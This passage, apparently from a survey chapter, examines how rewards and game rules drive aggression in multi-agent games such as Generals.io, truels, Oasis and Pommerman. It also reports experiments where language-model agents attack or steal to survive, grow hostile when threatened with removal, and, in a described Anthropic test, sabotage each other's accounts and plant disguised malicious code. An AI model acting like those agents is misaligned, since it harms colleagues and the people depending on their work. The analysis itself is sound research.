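In Generals.io, an online strategy game, the aggressive style turned out to be avoidable without changing the reward. Two players spread across a grid, gather armies and try to capture the opponent's base, called the general. Each sees only the area around its own territory. A player can also spend 40 to 50 units to capture a castle. This leaves the player weaker for a while, but the castle produces new units for the rest of the game.

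In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained an agent to imitate 16,320 games between people, each with at least one highly rated player. They then trained it further through self-play, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The resulting agent beat the imitation-only version in 68.8% of games, but its play had become one-sided, and it spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking. Experienced players who defended well could beat it.

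They then added small rewards for gaining land, army and castles relative to the opponent, using a form of reward shaping that doesn't change which policies are best. The new agent built up an advantage before attacking, took fewer unnecessary risks, and beat the agent trained without these rewards in 71.9% of 2,000 games. In this game, adding rewards for things other than attacking made the agent both less aggressive and stronger.

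Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, describes the aggressive style as a local optimum. Attacking early worked well enough that each update favored more of it, and the agent explored too little to find slower plans. The unshaped agent never invested in capturing a castle, which helps only much later, and probably only if the agent can already defend itself. Attacking may also be quicker to learn than defending. In the wargame studied in *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames*, attacking policies improved about 1.8 times as fast as defending ones for the same amount of computation.

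If aggression was a stage that the agent had failed to get past, longer training should help. A later agent fits this prediction, since it reached superhuman play with the same win-or-loss reward that had once produced an exploitable attacker. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained it from a random starting point on wins and losses alone, without human games or reward shaping. It ranked first on the public ladder in all ten weekly standings over two months. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and won 22 of 23 games against the earlier, shaped agent.

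The later agent trained for about 260 billion steps, compared with about 143 million for the earlier one. It also had a different kind of network, and during its training the two generals started close together and were moved further apart as the agent improved. Comparing the two agents can't show which of these changes mattered most.

A more controlled experiment supports the view that training time matters. Straka and colleagues trained eight smaller agents, four with reward shaping and four without, that otherwise differed only in random seed. After about a day, the shaped agents won 75% of their games against the unshaped ones. After two days they won 65%. By then two of the four pairs were evenly matched, while the shaped agent in the other two still had a large lead. Shaping clearly sped up learning, but the experiment ended too early to show whether the remaining gap would close.

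Shaping can also change how an agent plays. Straka found that agents trained with different weights on land, army and castles played visibly differently. One expanded faster, another hoarded its army and a third prioritized castles. In theory all three had the same best policies, but none trained long enough to reach one.

As in Gathering, the discount factor γ can also change how aggressive an agent is. Straka warns that with γ below 1, a losing agent will stall to put off its −1, while a winning one will take unnecessary risks to collect its +1 sooner. Both Generals.io agents used γ = 1 to avoid this. The fighters in Blade & Soul used 0.995, which makes a win 600 steps away worth only about 5% of an immediate one. Some of their hurry or delay may therefore have come from discounting rather than from the penalties meant to produce it.

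Straka and colleagues measured how often the superhuman agent wins, but not how often or how early it attacks, so its level of aggression remains unclear. Its games against itself last about 730 turns on average, which gives little sign that it rushes into reckless attacks. It may still attack often, but at moments when even the best human players struggle to punish it.

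## What changes with three or more players, or with teams?

Generals.io, Blade & Soul and Fanti's free-for-all are contests between two players, so only the fighters can benefit from a fight. With a third agent, a bystander can benefit too. If two agents fight and one dies, the bystander has one fewer rival without having taken any risk, and the winner may be too badly hurt to defend itself.

In the earlier calculation for Fanti's low rewards, an opponent's death was worth about 5 points to the survivor. With three agents, both survivors would benefit from a death, but only the attacker would have risked its own life, which was worth about 87 points. Each agent would therefore do better if another agent did the killing.

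### The shooter who does best by missing

Game theorists study this problem with the truel, a three-person duel. Flitney and Abbott's *Quantum two and three person duels* analyzes an ordinary truel before the quantum version. Alice hits her target one time in three, Bob two times in three, and Charles every time. They take turns firing in that order, with unlimited ammunition, until one is left. Any player may choose to fire into the air instead of at an opponent. The survivor gets a payoff of 1.

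Bob and Charles aim at each other while both are alive, because each would rather face Alice in the final duel. Alice's chance of winning depends on where she fires her first shot.

If she fires into the air, Bob kills Charles with probability 2/3. Alice then has the first shot in a duel with Bob. Her chance w of winning it satisfies w = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3)w, because she either hits at once or both miss and the duel starts again. This gives w = 3/7. If Bob misses Charles, Charles kills him and Alice gets one shot at Charles. Her overall chance is

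2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%

If she aims at Charles and hits, Bob has the first shot in the duel and Alice wins only one time in seven. If she misses, she is in the same position as if she had fired into the air. Her chance is

1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or about 31%

If she aims at Bob and hits, Charles shoots next and kills her, so her chance falls to 50/189, or about 26%.

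Alice, the worst shot, does best by missing on purpose. This gives her a 40% chance of surviving, compared with 38% for Bob and 22% for Charles. If she killed Charles instead, Bob's chance would rise to 86% and hers would fall to 14%.

Weak shooters also do well when everyone fires at once. In *The simultaneous truel* (Kilgour, 1971), each player chooses only whom to shoot at, and in many cases the game has a single equilibrium, in which the weakest shooter is the most likely to survive.

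### What a kill reward does to the bystander

If every kill earns the killer a reward k, in addition to the prize of 1 for the survivor, Bob and Charles still aim at each other. The table extends Flitney and Abbott's example to two values of k.

| Alice's first shot | Chance of surviving | Expected reward, k = 0.5 | Expected reward, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 40% | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| At Charles | 31% | 0.63 | 0.96 |
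| At Bob | 26% | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Hitting Charles now earns Alice k immediately, plus one chance in seven of the prize and a second kill. She prefers this to firing into the air if

k + (1 + k)/7 > 25(1 + k)/63

which means that k must be above 16/47, or about a third of the prize. When k is above 25/38, or about two thirds, even shooting at Bob is better than missing on purpose, although hitting him means certain death.

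A kill reward encourages attacks because only the killer receives it. Without it, Bob gets most of the benefit of Charles's death, so Alice has good reason to stay out of the fight. Fanti never ran a game with three agents, but Fanti's kill reward of 100 equalled the highest possible discounted value of survival, so in one it might well have been large enough to draw in a bystander.

In a game with health scores, a kill reward also affects when a bystander attacks. Two agents may wear each other down over many strikes, but only the agent that lands the last strike collects the reward. A third agent can wait until one of them is nearly dead and then land that strike itself. Other things being equal, the reward therefore discourages agents from starting long fights and encourages them to join other agents' fights near the end.

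### How much depends on the rules

Agents in a survival game don't take turns, so a truel in which the next shooter is chosen at random is a closer match. According to *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, the weakest player in this version gains nothing by firing into the air and ends up aiming at the strongest. If the players hit 80%, 60% and 40% of the time and each aims at its stronger opponent, their chances of winning are 30%, 33% and 37%, so the weakest is still the most likely to win.

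Holding fire helps less here because the surviving opponent no longer always gets the next shot after a kill. With these hit rates, the weakest player would win 36% of the time by waiting until one opponent was dead and 37% by joining in. The bystander's advantage therefore comes mostly from being the least attractive target. A learning agent would struggle to detect the one-percentage-point difference between fighting and waiting.

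All three players can also survive under some rules. Flitney and Abbott note that if all are perfect shots with unlimited rounds, nobody wants to kill first, because the killer becomes the remaining opponent's only target. In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) analyse perfect shots who want above all to survive and then want as few others as possible to survive. With a fixed, known number of rounds, no equilibrium leaves all three alive. When there are several rounds, one player survives if they fire in turn, with all the shooting in the first two rounds, and nobody survives if they fire simultaneously.

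Kilgour and Brams reached a similar conclusion in a 1997 survey of truels. According to *Truel in the Sun* (2020), they found that an indefinite number of rounds can deter players from shooting, since nobody can plan to get the last shot. Fanti's shrinking safe zone has the opposite effect, because the agents can anticipate the end of the game.

Players in Bossert and colleagues' model want others dead even when they are harmless, but a reward for survival alone gives no such motive. In *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel*, Kehagias (2023) studied two players who earn 1 point for each turn they are alive and nothing for a kill. Always shooting is an equilibrium, and so is never shooting. If each shot hits half the time and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the formulas give each player 100 points when neither shoots and about 34 when both do.

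But the peaceful equilibrium is fragile. Against an opponent that never shoots, a player neither gains nor loses by shooting. Any chance that the opponent will shoot makes shooting strictly better, and so does any reward for kills, unless the opponent would retaliate. Kehagias points out that when kills are rewarded, peace can still leave both players better off than war if they care enough about the future. Even then, each player may be tempted to shoot.

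In *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, Ilinskiy, Izmalkov and Savvateev (2024) study a game that ends with a payoff of zero for everyone if all three players hold fire in a row, so someone has to shoot for any player to earn anything. They found an equilibrium in which the strongest player is the most likely to survive, because the two stronger players hold back until the weakest has to shoot at one of them. This equilibrium requires the two stronger players to act before the weakest, and it requires players to remember who shot at whom. Fanti's agents could not have learned it because they had no memory.

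There is little theory for more than three players. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024) proves that an equilibrium exists for any number of shooters who must always fire at someone, but leaves the version in which they may hold fire to future work. Evidence about larger groups comes mainly from experiments in which agents are trained.

### Food for two

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained three agents in a simulated physical world called Oasis, where the food can support only two of them. Each agent starts with the maximum health of 20 and loses 1 per step. The food provides between 2.1 and 2.7 health per step, depending on the episode. At each step an agent can eat, attack or do neither, and an attack takes 5 health from an opponent close in front of it.

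An agent earns 1 for each step it is alive and loses 100 when it dies. It then waits at the edge of the area for 100 steps, earning nothing, before it can return. At Baker's discount factor of 0.998, dying reduces an agent's discounted return by about 190 points compared with surviving. An agent earns nothing for killing another, but the kill temporarily removes a competitor, as in Gathering.

Two agents have a great advantage over one, because a healthy agent that isn't eating dies on the fourth step when one opponent attacks it, but on the second when both do. Any two of the three could form an alliance, but it is hard to settle on which two and then stay loyal. In Baker's example, Alice and Bob attack Eve, and Bob is hurt. When Eve returns with full health, Alice has to choose between defending her weakened ally and joining Eve against him.

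Agents trained only on their own rewards never solved this problem. They died more often and earned less reward than agents trained with Baker's method, and their deaths were split almost evenly among the three agents. Any alliances they formed seem not to have lasted.

### Training agents that don't know who their friends are

Baker's method changes the rewards during training and restores the original ones afterwards. At the start of each training episode, the program randomly divides the agents into groups of one or more. Each agent's reward becomes a randomly weighted average of the rewards in its group. Suppose Alice's weights are 0.75 for herself and 0.25 for Bob. If she survives a step (reward 1) in which Bob dies (reward −100), she receives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−100), or −24.25. In the next episode, her reward may depend heavily on Eve's and not at all on Bob's.

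The agents see these weights only through random noise. The program draws the noise level separately for each agent and each relationship, and includes it in what the agent observes. Alice may therefore know that Bob shares her rewards while Bob is much less certain of it. An agent with poor information has to judge from the others' behavior whether they share its rewards, which gives it a reason to respond to kindness and hostility. Baker's agents can do this because they have memory, which Fanti's agents lack.

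The test has no reward sharing or noise, so each agent again earns only its own rewards. Any cooperation that remains was learned under the altered rewards.

Baker first tested the method on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging results over ten training runs, as in all the experiments. Selfish agents learned to always defect, which is equivalent to attacking in the earlier table. Agents trained with random sharing cooperated with each other and defected more against an opponent that always defected. When both agents received the same noisy information, they went back to defecting. This supports Baker's explanation that agents learn to respond to each other because one knows something the other doesn't.

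In Oasis, agents trained this way died less often and earned more than the selfish ones. When training included uncertainty about the weights, one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The other two had learned to share the food and keep the third away from it.

The alliances were still imperfect. When Baker separately trained agents in fixed teams of two against one, the pairs controlled the food consistently and earned more. Learning was also slow. A thousand rounds of training took about 3.8 million episodes, or nearly 4 billion steps at the average episode length, compared with 10 million steps in each of Fanti's variants. Fanti's agents would probably not have had time to learn an alliance even if the game had rewarded one.

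### Is it peace if one agent does the dying?

If the excluded agent never reaches the food, it lives about 20 steps after each return and then waits another 100. It earns about −80 points per cycle, so it would be better off never returning. Its opponents each earn 120 points over the same cycle.

Some deaths are unavoidable in Oasis, because three agents need 3 health per step and the food provides at most 2.7. The agents could in principle take turns going hungry, which would spread the deaths evenly without any fighting. An even spread therefore doesn't by itself show that the agents fought, nor does a low number of deaths show that they have stopped attacking. Baker's count doesn't distinguish deaths by starvation from killings by opponents. A successful alliance might rarely need to attack if the third agent had learned to stay away from the food.

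The two allies may avoid fighting each other, but they exclude the third agent by attacking it or threatening to. This is better described as a successful coalition than as peace. Total deaths and average reward alone don't show the difference, so it helps to record who attacks whom and how the deaths are distributed.

Agents can also exclude one another without violence. In Prisoner's Buddy, another of Baker's games, two agents that choose each other as partners earn 2 each, and an agent whose choice is not returned loses 2. With five players, the agents trained by random sharing formed stable pairs, which left at least one player out. An unpaired player can sit out and earn nothing, whereas an agent that dies in Oasis receives −100.

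Agents can have overlapping relationships instead of belonging to closed teams. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025), each agent has a string of artificial genes. Its reward is its own payoff plus h times the other agent's payoff, where h is the share of genes the two have in common. If helping lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, helping increases its reward when c < hb, and the 64 agents learned to follow this rule closely. Alice can be related to both Bob and Eve while those two are unrelated, so she may cooperate with both even as they fight each other. The experiments used only Prisoner's Dilemmas without combat, so they don't show whether this kind of relatedness would break up the two-against-one alliances of Oasis.

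### Two against two

In Fanti's team variants, the rules fix who the allies are. Two teams of two play in the same walled room. Agents cannot hurt their teammates and can give items only to them, and teammates always receive the same reward.

| Payments | Boxes | Team returns during training | Kills per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Rise until about 4 million steps, then fall | Peak near 3 million steps, higher than under medium but still close to zero |
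| Medium | No | Rise until about 4 million steps, then fall | Highest between 2 and 4 million steps, then decline slowly |
| Medium | Yes | The same pattern, less clearly | Noisy and close to zero |
| High | Yes | Do not follow this pattern | Rise slowly to about the level under low |

Agents in all four variants struck opponents that came within reach, but none sought them out. Two of these variants used the medium rewards, and agents given those rewards in the free-for-all had learned not to attack. Fanti suggests that chance or shared rewards may explain the difference.

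A more specific explanation is the rule for when an episode ends. In the two-player game, the first kill ended the episode and cut off the killer's income. With two teams, the first kill leaves the killer's team with one fewer dangerous opponent, and the episode ends only when the second opponent is killed too. An agent therefore has a reason to spare the last opponent that doesn't apply to the first. But it has no memory and sees only a cone in front of it, so it often cannot tell whether the opponent it has met is the last one. Striking whatever comes within reach may therefore be sensible. Ending the episode at the first death in either team would test this explanation.

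The low and high team variants both include boxes, so boxes cannot explain any difference between them, though they might in the free-for-all. The two variants had similar numbers of kills, so a reward of 100 per kill again produced no clear increase in killing. However, the variants also differ in their ending conditions and death penalties.

### Why the returns fell

Fanti compared agents from the low and medium variants after 4 million and 10 million steps. At 4 million, they followed the safe zone fairly reliably and tended to gather near its center. By the end of training, they scattered into different corners of the map, often outside the zone, where one member of each team frequently died early. They were just as ready as before to attack an opponent within reach.

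Fanti thought it more likely that the agents had learned to avoid opponents than that they had forgotten what they had learned earlier. An opponent's weapon does much more damage per step than the area outside the zone, so keeping away from opponents can be more urgent than staying inside, even though spending too long outside harms the agent later. As in the Agar.io experiment, agents that had become dangerous to each other ended up apart, so a low number of attacks is partly due to a lack of opportunities.

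Shared rewards make this mistake harder to unlearn, because the team keeps collecting its survival reward as long as either member is alive. Suppose an agent leaves the zone and dies 30 steps later, and its teammate lives for 220 steps after that. If the agent were rewarded only for its own survival, its discounted return from the moment it left would be about 26. With the shared reward it is about 92, the same as if the agent had survived alongside its teammate, so training gives it hardly any signal that leaving the zone was a mistake.

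The careless agent isn't free-riding in the usual sense, because teammates with identical rewards have identical interests, so it can't gain at their expense by leaving the work to them. A living teammate can help the team by fighting or supplying healing items. But fights were rare and the agents never shared items, so the benefit was too small or too distant for them to learn much from it. Fanti notes that the hide-and-seek game discussed earlier instead punished hiders directly for playing badly.

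### When only the last survivor wins

Pommerman, a research version of the video game Bomberman, puts four players on an 11-by-11 board. They lay bombs that break wooden walls and kill anyone caught in the blast, including the player who laid the bomb. In the free-for-all described by *Pommerman* (2018), the game ends when at most one player is alive. It ends in a tie if time runs out or the last players die at the same moment.

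*Backplay* (2018) gives the learning agent a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for any other result, in games of up to 800 steps. In a second version, the agent also gets 0.1 for each item it collects. Neither version directly rewards kills, so an agent benefits just as much if its opponents kill each other or themselves. If every game had a winner, four equally good players would each win a quarter of the time and earn −0.5 on average. If all four hid until time ran out, each would earn −1.

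Researchers have reported passive play in Pommerman, although these rewards should in theory discourage stalemates. A tie is as bad as dying, so an agent with no other way to win cannot do worse by attacking. There are two likely reasons for the passive play.

Discounting makes a late loss count for less than an early one. At γ = 0.99, a −1 that arrives after 50 steps counts for −0.61 at the start of the game, while a −1 after 800 steps counts for about −0.0003. An agent trained with this discount factor has a strong incentive to run out the clock rather than risk an early death, even though both earn the same final score. Straka's warning that losing agents will stall applies fully here.

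Untrained agents also blow themselves up. *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* (2020) lists frequent suicides among the main difficulties of the game, because they make the rewards noisy. An agent can win because an opponent killed itself, and training then strengthens whatever the agent was doing at the time. With four players, it is hard to tell whose action decided the result. If an untrained agent's bombs kill it more often than they kill others, it will learn to stop laying them before it learns to avoid the blasts.

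*Backplay* made this easier by starting training near the end of recorded games and gradually moving the starting point back. Agents trained this way did much better than agents that always started at the beginning, and one learned to throw bombs, which the player in the recordings had never done. The rewards were the same, so the earlier agents' weaker play was due more to what they had failed to learn than to what the game rewarded.

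### Crowds

The food-gathering game in *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) puts hundreds of agents on a grid with a limited amount of food. They earn rewards for eating and none for killing each other. After training, they rushed to the food first but tried to kill other agents that came close. In the later version, MAgent2, agents gain 5 for finishing a piece of food and 0.5 for each strike at it, and lose 0.1 for every attack and 1 for dying. Killing a rival therefore slightly reduces an agent's reward, and can increase it only through the food the rival leaves behind. The documentation includes a prediction that agents will leave each other alone until food runs short, but no measurements to confirm it.

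*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) models a large online game in which agents search for food and water and can fight. Agents were rewarded only for survival, earning 1 for each step they were alive. As the number of agents grew, they spread over more of the map and learned to judge a position partly by where the others stood. This resembles the scattering in Fanti's team variants. However, agents may keep apart to find uneaten food as much as to avoid attack, and the spread alone doesn't show which matters more. Later versions of Neural MMO mostly reward agents for completing assigned tasks, so they don't test whether survival rewards alone would produce the same behavior.

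## Do language-model agents attack under the same pressures?

A large language model is a neural network trained first to continue text and then to follow instructions. Researchers can have one play a survival game by giving it a prompt (input text) that describes the rules and the current situation and asks for an action. The model replies in words, a program carries out the action, and the next prompt describes what happened.

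The game's rewards never change the language model, so a kill reward can affect its behavior only if the prompt mentions it. Fanti's agents attacked more often if their earlier attacks had led to reward, but a language model that attacks on the first turn has never played the game before. Its tendency to attack must come from its earlier training and the prompt. Experiments of this kind therefore show how a model's existing dispositions respond to circumstances, but they can't show what agents would learn from an incentive.

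Attacks by language-model agents are harder to interpret than attacks by agents trained only on rewards. A language model learned from human writing, which is full of survival stories, so it may attack because a desperate character in such a story would. It may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested.

### Two agents and no food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) puts language models in a grid world where an agent dies if it runs out of energy. Moving uses 2 units, staying still uses 1, and a food source provides 50. Agents can share energy, reproduce, send messages, or kill an agent they can see and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

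In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Killing the other agent could only postpone the attacker's own death, though the agents didn't know that no food would appear. The last column shows the results when the prompt also included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
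|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as large as Gemini 2.5 Flash's would occur about 18% of the time.

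GPT-4o attacked less often when the prompt included a sentence calling the situation a game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its attacks may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. The drop is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o attacked because it thought nothing was at stake. But role-play would explain the drop equally well, since the prompt reads more like a survival story without that sentence. The prompt also includes an instruction for each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings", which encourages it to play a character. One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

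Preliminary tests with milder wording produced similar behavior, so the word "kill" in the prompt probably didn't cause the attacks. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, so the results don't support the study's claim that larger models are more aggressive.

The two-agent test had no well-fed pair for comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity. In a longer simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o often shared energy but sometimes attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked, so these models can evidently kill even when they aren't starving.

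### Does more scarcity bring more attacks?

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied scarcity by changing how much each agent had to eat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlled 16 agents on a nine-by-nine grid. They could gather food, trade, rest, or spend a token to injure an agent in the same square. Eight sites together produced 24 units of food per turn. The second column divides those 24 units by the amount each agent had to eat.

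| Food each agent needs per turn | Agents the supply can feed | Attacks | Trades | Turns played | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two games) | 12 | 76 and 85 | 11 and 12 | 60 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 63 | 12 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | about 5 | 61 | 29 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 39 | 16 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | about 3 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

The number of attacks fell steadily as food became scarcer, while trade peaked at intermediate levels of scarcity. However, agents in the harsher games died sooner and had less time to attack. In one game at the lowest level of scarcity, 76 of 648 actions (12%) were attacks, compared with 19 of 201 (9%) at the highest. The agents' readiness to attack therefore changed little, and it neither rose steadily nor peaked.

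Each level had only one game, except the lowest, which had two, so the peak in trade in particular could be due to chance. Even the mildest setting produced enough food for only 12 of the 16 agents, and attacks might have been much rarer with enough for everyone.

Pasichnyk also ran one game in which agents needed little food but competed to reproduce. No agent attacked in 40 turns, although 7 of the 19 died. Pasichnyk attributes the lack of attacks to the competition for mates. But this game also had a smaller map, and agents could send messages, so the cause is unclear.

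Scarcity had a clearer effect in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), where five language-model agents shared a limited resource and voted on their own laws. Under the worst scarcity, the harvest couldn't support all five. How readily the agents sacrificed one another or themselves depended on how scarce the resource was and on a single sentence of framing in the prompt. Agents with saved resources were much less inclined to exile anyone.

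Survival pressure can also lead agents to help each other. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use up a text budget as they write and stop operating when it runs out. When the setting changed from competitive to cooperative, agents began donating some of their budget to reactivate others, which sometimes shut down the donors.

### Taking food from people

In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed a robot, its owner and another person in an isolated town with no new food. Language models played all three characters. Each character started with 15 units of food and needed 3 per day to stay healthy. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo each played the robot in three runs.

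No robot killed anyone or stole food. DeepSeek-R1 committed the most violations of the study's ethical rules, about four per run, most of them spying. Another language model identified the violations and counted watching a person for a chance to get extra food as spying.

The food shortage hardly affected these runs, because the robots didn't eat the food they had. On average, they died within one to four days with 8 to 12 of their 15 units of food left. The lack of theft is therefore weak evidence that they were showing restraint, since a robot that ignores its own food has little reason to take another's.

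In a second test, the robot started with no food, its owner with 10 units and the other person with 100. Chen and colleagues collected ten plans from each of three models, covering only the robot's first day. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 17 thefts, o4-mini's contained two and DeepSeek-V3's contained none. No plan involved killing or physical harm. When they added a prompt asking for ethical behavior, the plans contained no thefts.

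However, the prompt in this study made avoiding death the robot's "top priority" and suggested a method by mentioning that people can rob and steal. DeepSeek-R1 may have planned to steal because it was following these instructions closely, while DeepSeek-V3 planned no thefts under the same conditions. The plans also don't show whether either model would have carried out a theft.

### Rivalry without weapons

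Agents can turn on their rivals even when they cannot physically attack them. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) work on the same task over several rounds while reading each other's answers. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models in the prompt that they were in a zero-sum game with a single winner and that the loser "will be removed from the platform".

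Another language model scored the answers for aggressiveness from 0 to 4. In the last column, a neutral judge commented on the quality of the answers after each round.

| Task | Ordinary debate | Winner takes all | Winner takes all, neutral judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a factual answer | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Writing a research proposal | 0.06 | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| Writing a persuasive essay | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.62 |

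Competition made the models more aggressive, especially on tasks without a correct answer. On those tasks, a model can't win just by being right, so it has more reason to make its rivals look bad. The score somewhat overstates the hostility because it counts calling another model's idea incomplete or inferior, which is normal in any debate.

The judge reduced aggression on all three tasks, but accuracy on the factual one fell from 20% to 10%. In another version, the debaters voted to eliminate the one with the worst answer. Aggressiveness was about 40% lower for essays and 80% lower for proposals than in the basic competitive version, even though agents could now actually be removed. A debater that insults its rivals may be the one they vote out, much as players in a truel are most likely to shoot at the most dangerous opponent.

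The competitive prompt introduced the single winner and the threat of removal together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Role-play is also a likely explanation, because the prompt describes a ruthless contest and the models wrote as if they were in one. Removing only the sentence about the loser would show how much the threat mattered.

### Three copies and one program

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a test with no survival story and no announced contest, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of the same model each received instructions to rewrite a program in a different programming language. Each copy had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the program ran on a fourth that all three could reach. At first the copies didn't know about each other.

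Copies of every model tested soon began to treat interference with their work as deliberate and to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another copy's work. A copy could finish its task only if the others stopped overwriting its work, so it had an indirect incentive to lock them out, even though nothing rewarded sabotage directly.

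Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, most episodes ended with one copy forcibly excluding the others or with no settlement at all. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, but in some of the Mythos episodes a copy first won by force and later restored the others' access. Because the truce rate reflects only how conflicts ended, it is a poor measure of how often the copies attacked. The number of episodes in which no copy disabled another would be a better measure of restraint.

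Much of the sabotage looks like what research on social dilemmas calls fear, because the copies took interference for hostility and tried to protect their own work. Some stopped once they realized that the others were following different instructions. They apologized, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. But the instructions were still incompatible, so better information alone couldn't settle the conflict. Some copies of Mythos 5 held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their tasks. The copy working in Rust had proposed measures likely to favor Rust.

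Role-play is a less convincing explanation here than in the survival games, because the task looked like ordinary programming and Anthropic had seen similar behavior in real use. A copy of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, noted that locking out the others could be "potentially harmful to real colleagues". That copy evidently thought the situation might be real, but a single note is weak evidence about the other episodes. The experiment varied only the model, so it doesn't show which part of the set-up triggers the sabotage. Giving all three copies the same target language, or telling them about each other at the start, would test this.

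### Newer models in towns and war games

The survival games above used models that are now at least a generation old. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones in a simulated town where ten agents could work, vote, steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings. The prompt prohibited stealing, punching and arson, but nothing enforced the rules. Each simulation was meant to last 15 days.

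| Model | Violence | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Extreme | 0, all dead within four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Extreme | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | Low | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | Medium | 3 |

Agents in these towns die only when they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them, so a punch can't kill. This is why every agent could survive in the violent Gemini town while the fairly peaceful GPT-5-mini town died out. The survivor count is therefore a poor measure of aggression here, as it was in the harsher games of Pasichnyk's experiment. Akkil and colleagues report similar overall results across several runs of each set-up, but give figures for only one run of each.

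Some of the violence probably came from the roles that the prompts assigned. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that in a rebuilt version of the town with Grok 4.20, one agent, whose profile called for "physical confrontations", committed 90% of the crimes. Removing the benefits of crime made no consistent difference. A trained agent would probably respond to losing those benefits, at least after enough practice, but an agent playing an aggressive character has no such reason to change. The role alone isn't enough to cause violence, though, because the Claude town used the same roles and recorded no crimes.

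Changes to the rules had more consistent effects in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which tested four models, including GPT-5, in 320 war games. Each model played 20 games under each of four conditions. War broke out in 65% of games in the basic version, 81% with more players, and 100% when the agents were told that the game would last exactly ten rounds. Letting the agents communicate made war less common.

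The result for a known last round resembles the truels in which a fixed number of rounds rules out peace among all three players. With 20 games per model and condition, it is also much less likely to be due to chance than the differences in the smaller studies. The models may have worked out that they had nothing to lose by fighting at the end. They may also have recognized the situation, because game theory textbooks explain why cooperation breaks down when players know which round is last. Testing the models on unfamiliar rules that create the same incentive would help separate reasoning from recall.

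### Programs that respond to a score

Reward again plays a role in Gallego's experiment, because the language model revised each Gathering program after seeing its score. This is a little like training, although the model itself doesn't change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each went through the process three times for each type of feedback.

One of the programs written with only the average reward as feedback fired at any wounded rival directly ahead, chased wounded rivals up to eight squares away, and shot at healthy ones within two squares. It fled when one more hit would remove it. Chasing wounded rivals is a form of seeking combat, which none of Fanti's trained agents learned to do.

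Hunting was much easier for these programs than for Fanti's agents because they could read every agent's position on the map and had ready-made functions for finding paths and aiming the beam. This fits Leibo and colleagues' explanation that trained agents have difficulty learning to aim, although the two games are too different for a direct comparison.

The score is an average over all the agents, so it gives them little reason to attack. The idea of fighting more likely came from the prompt, which described the beam as a way to remove "rivals", and from what the model had learned about such games in training.

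Wording may also have influenced the peaceful programs. The models received the peace score with a definition, "absence of aggressive beaming". Gallego told them to maximize only the reward, but the definition could still have suggested that firing was undesirable. Providing the score without the definition would test whether the number alone has the same effect.

A closer comparison with trained agents would give each agent its own program and revise it according to the apples that agent collected. A program could then raise its score by removing a rival, as a trained agent can in Gathering. Varying how fast the apples grow back would show whether language models write more combat into their programs when attacking brings in more apples.

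## How can a designer set rewards to get the intended level of aggression?

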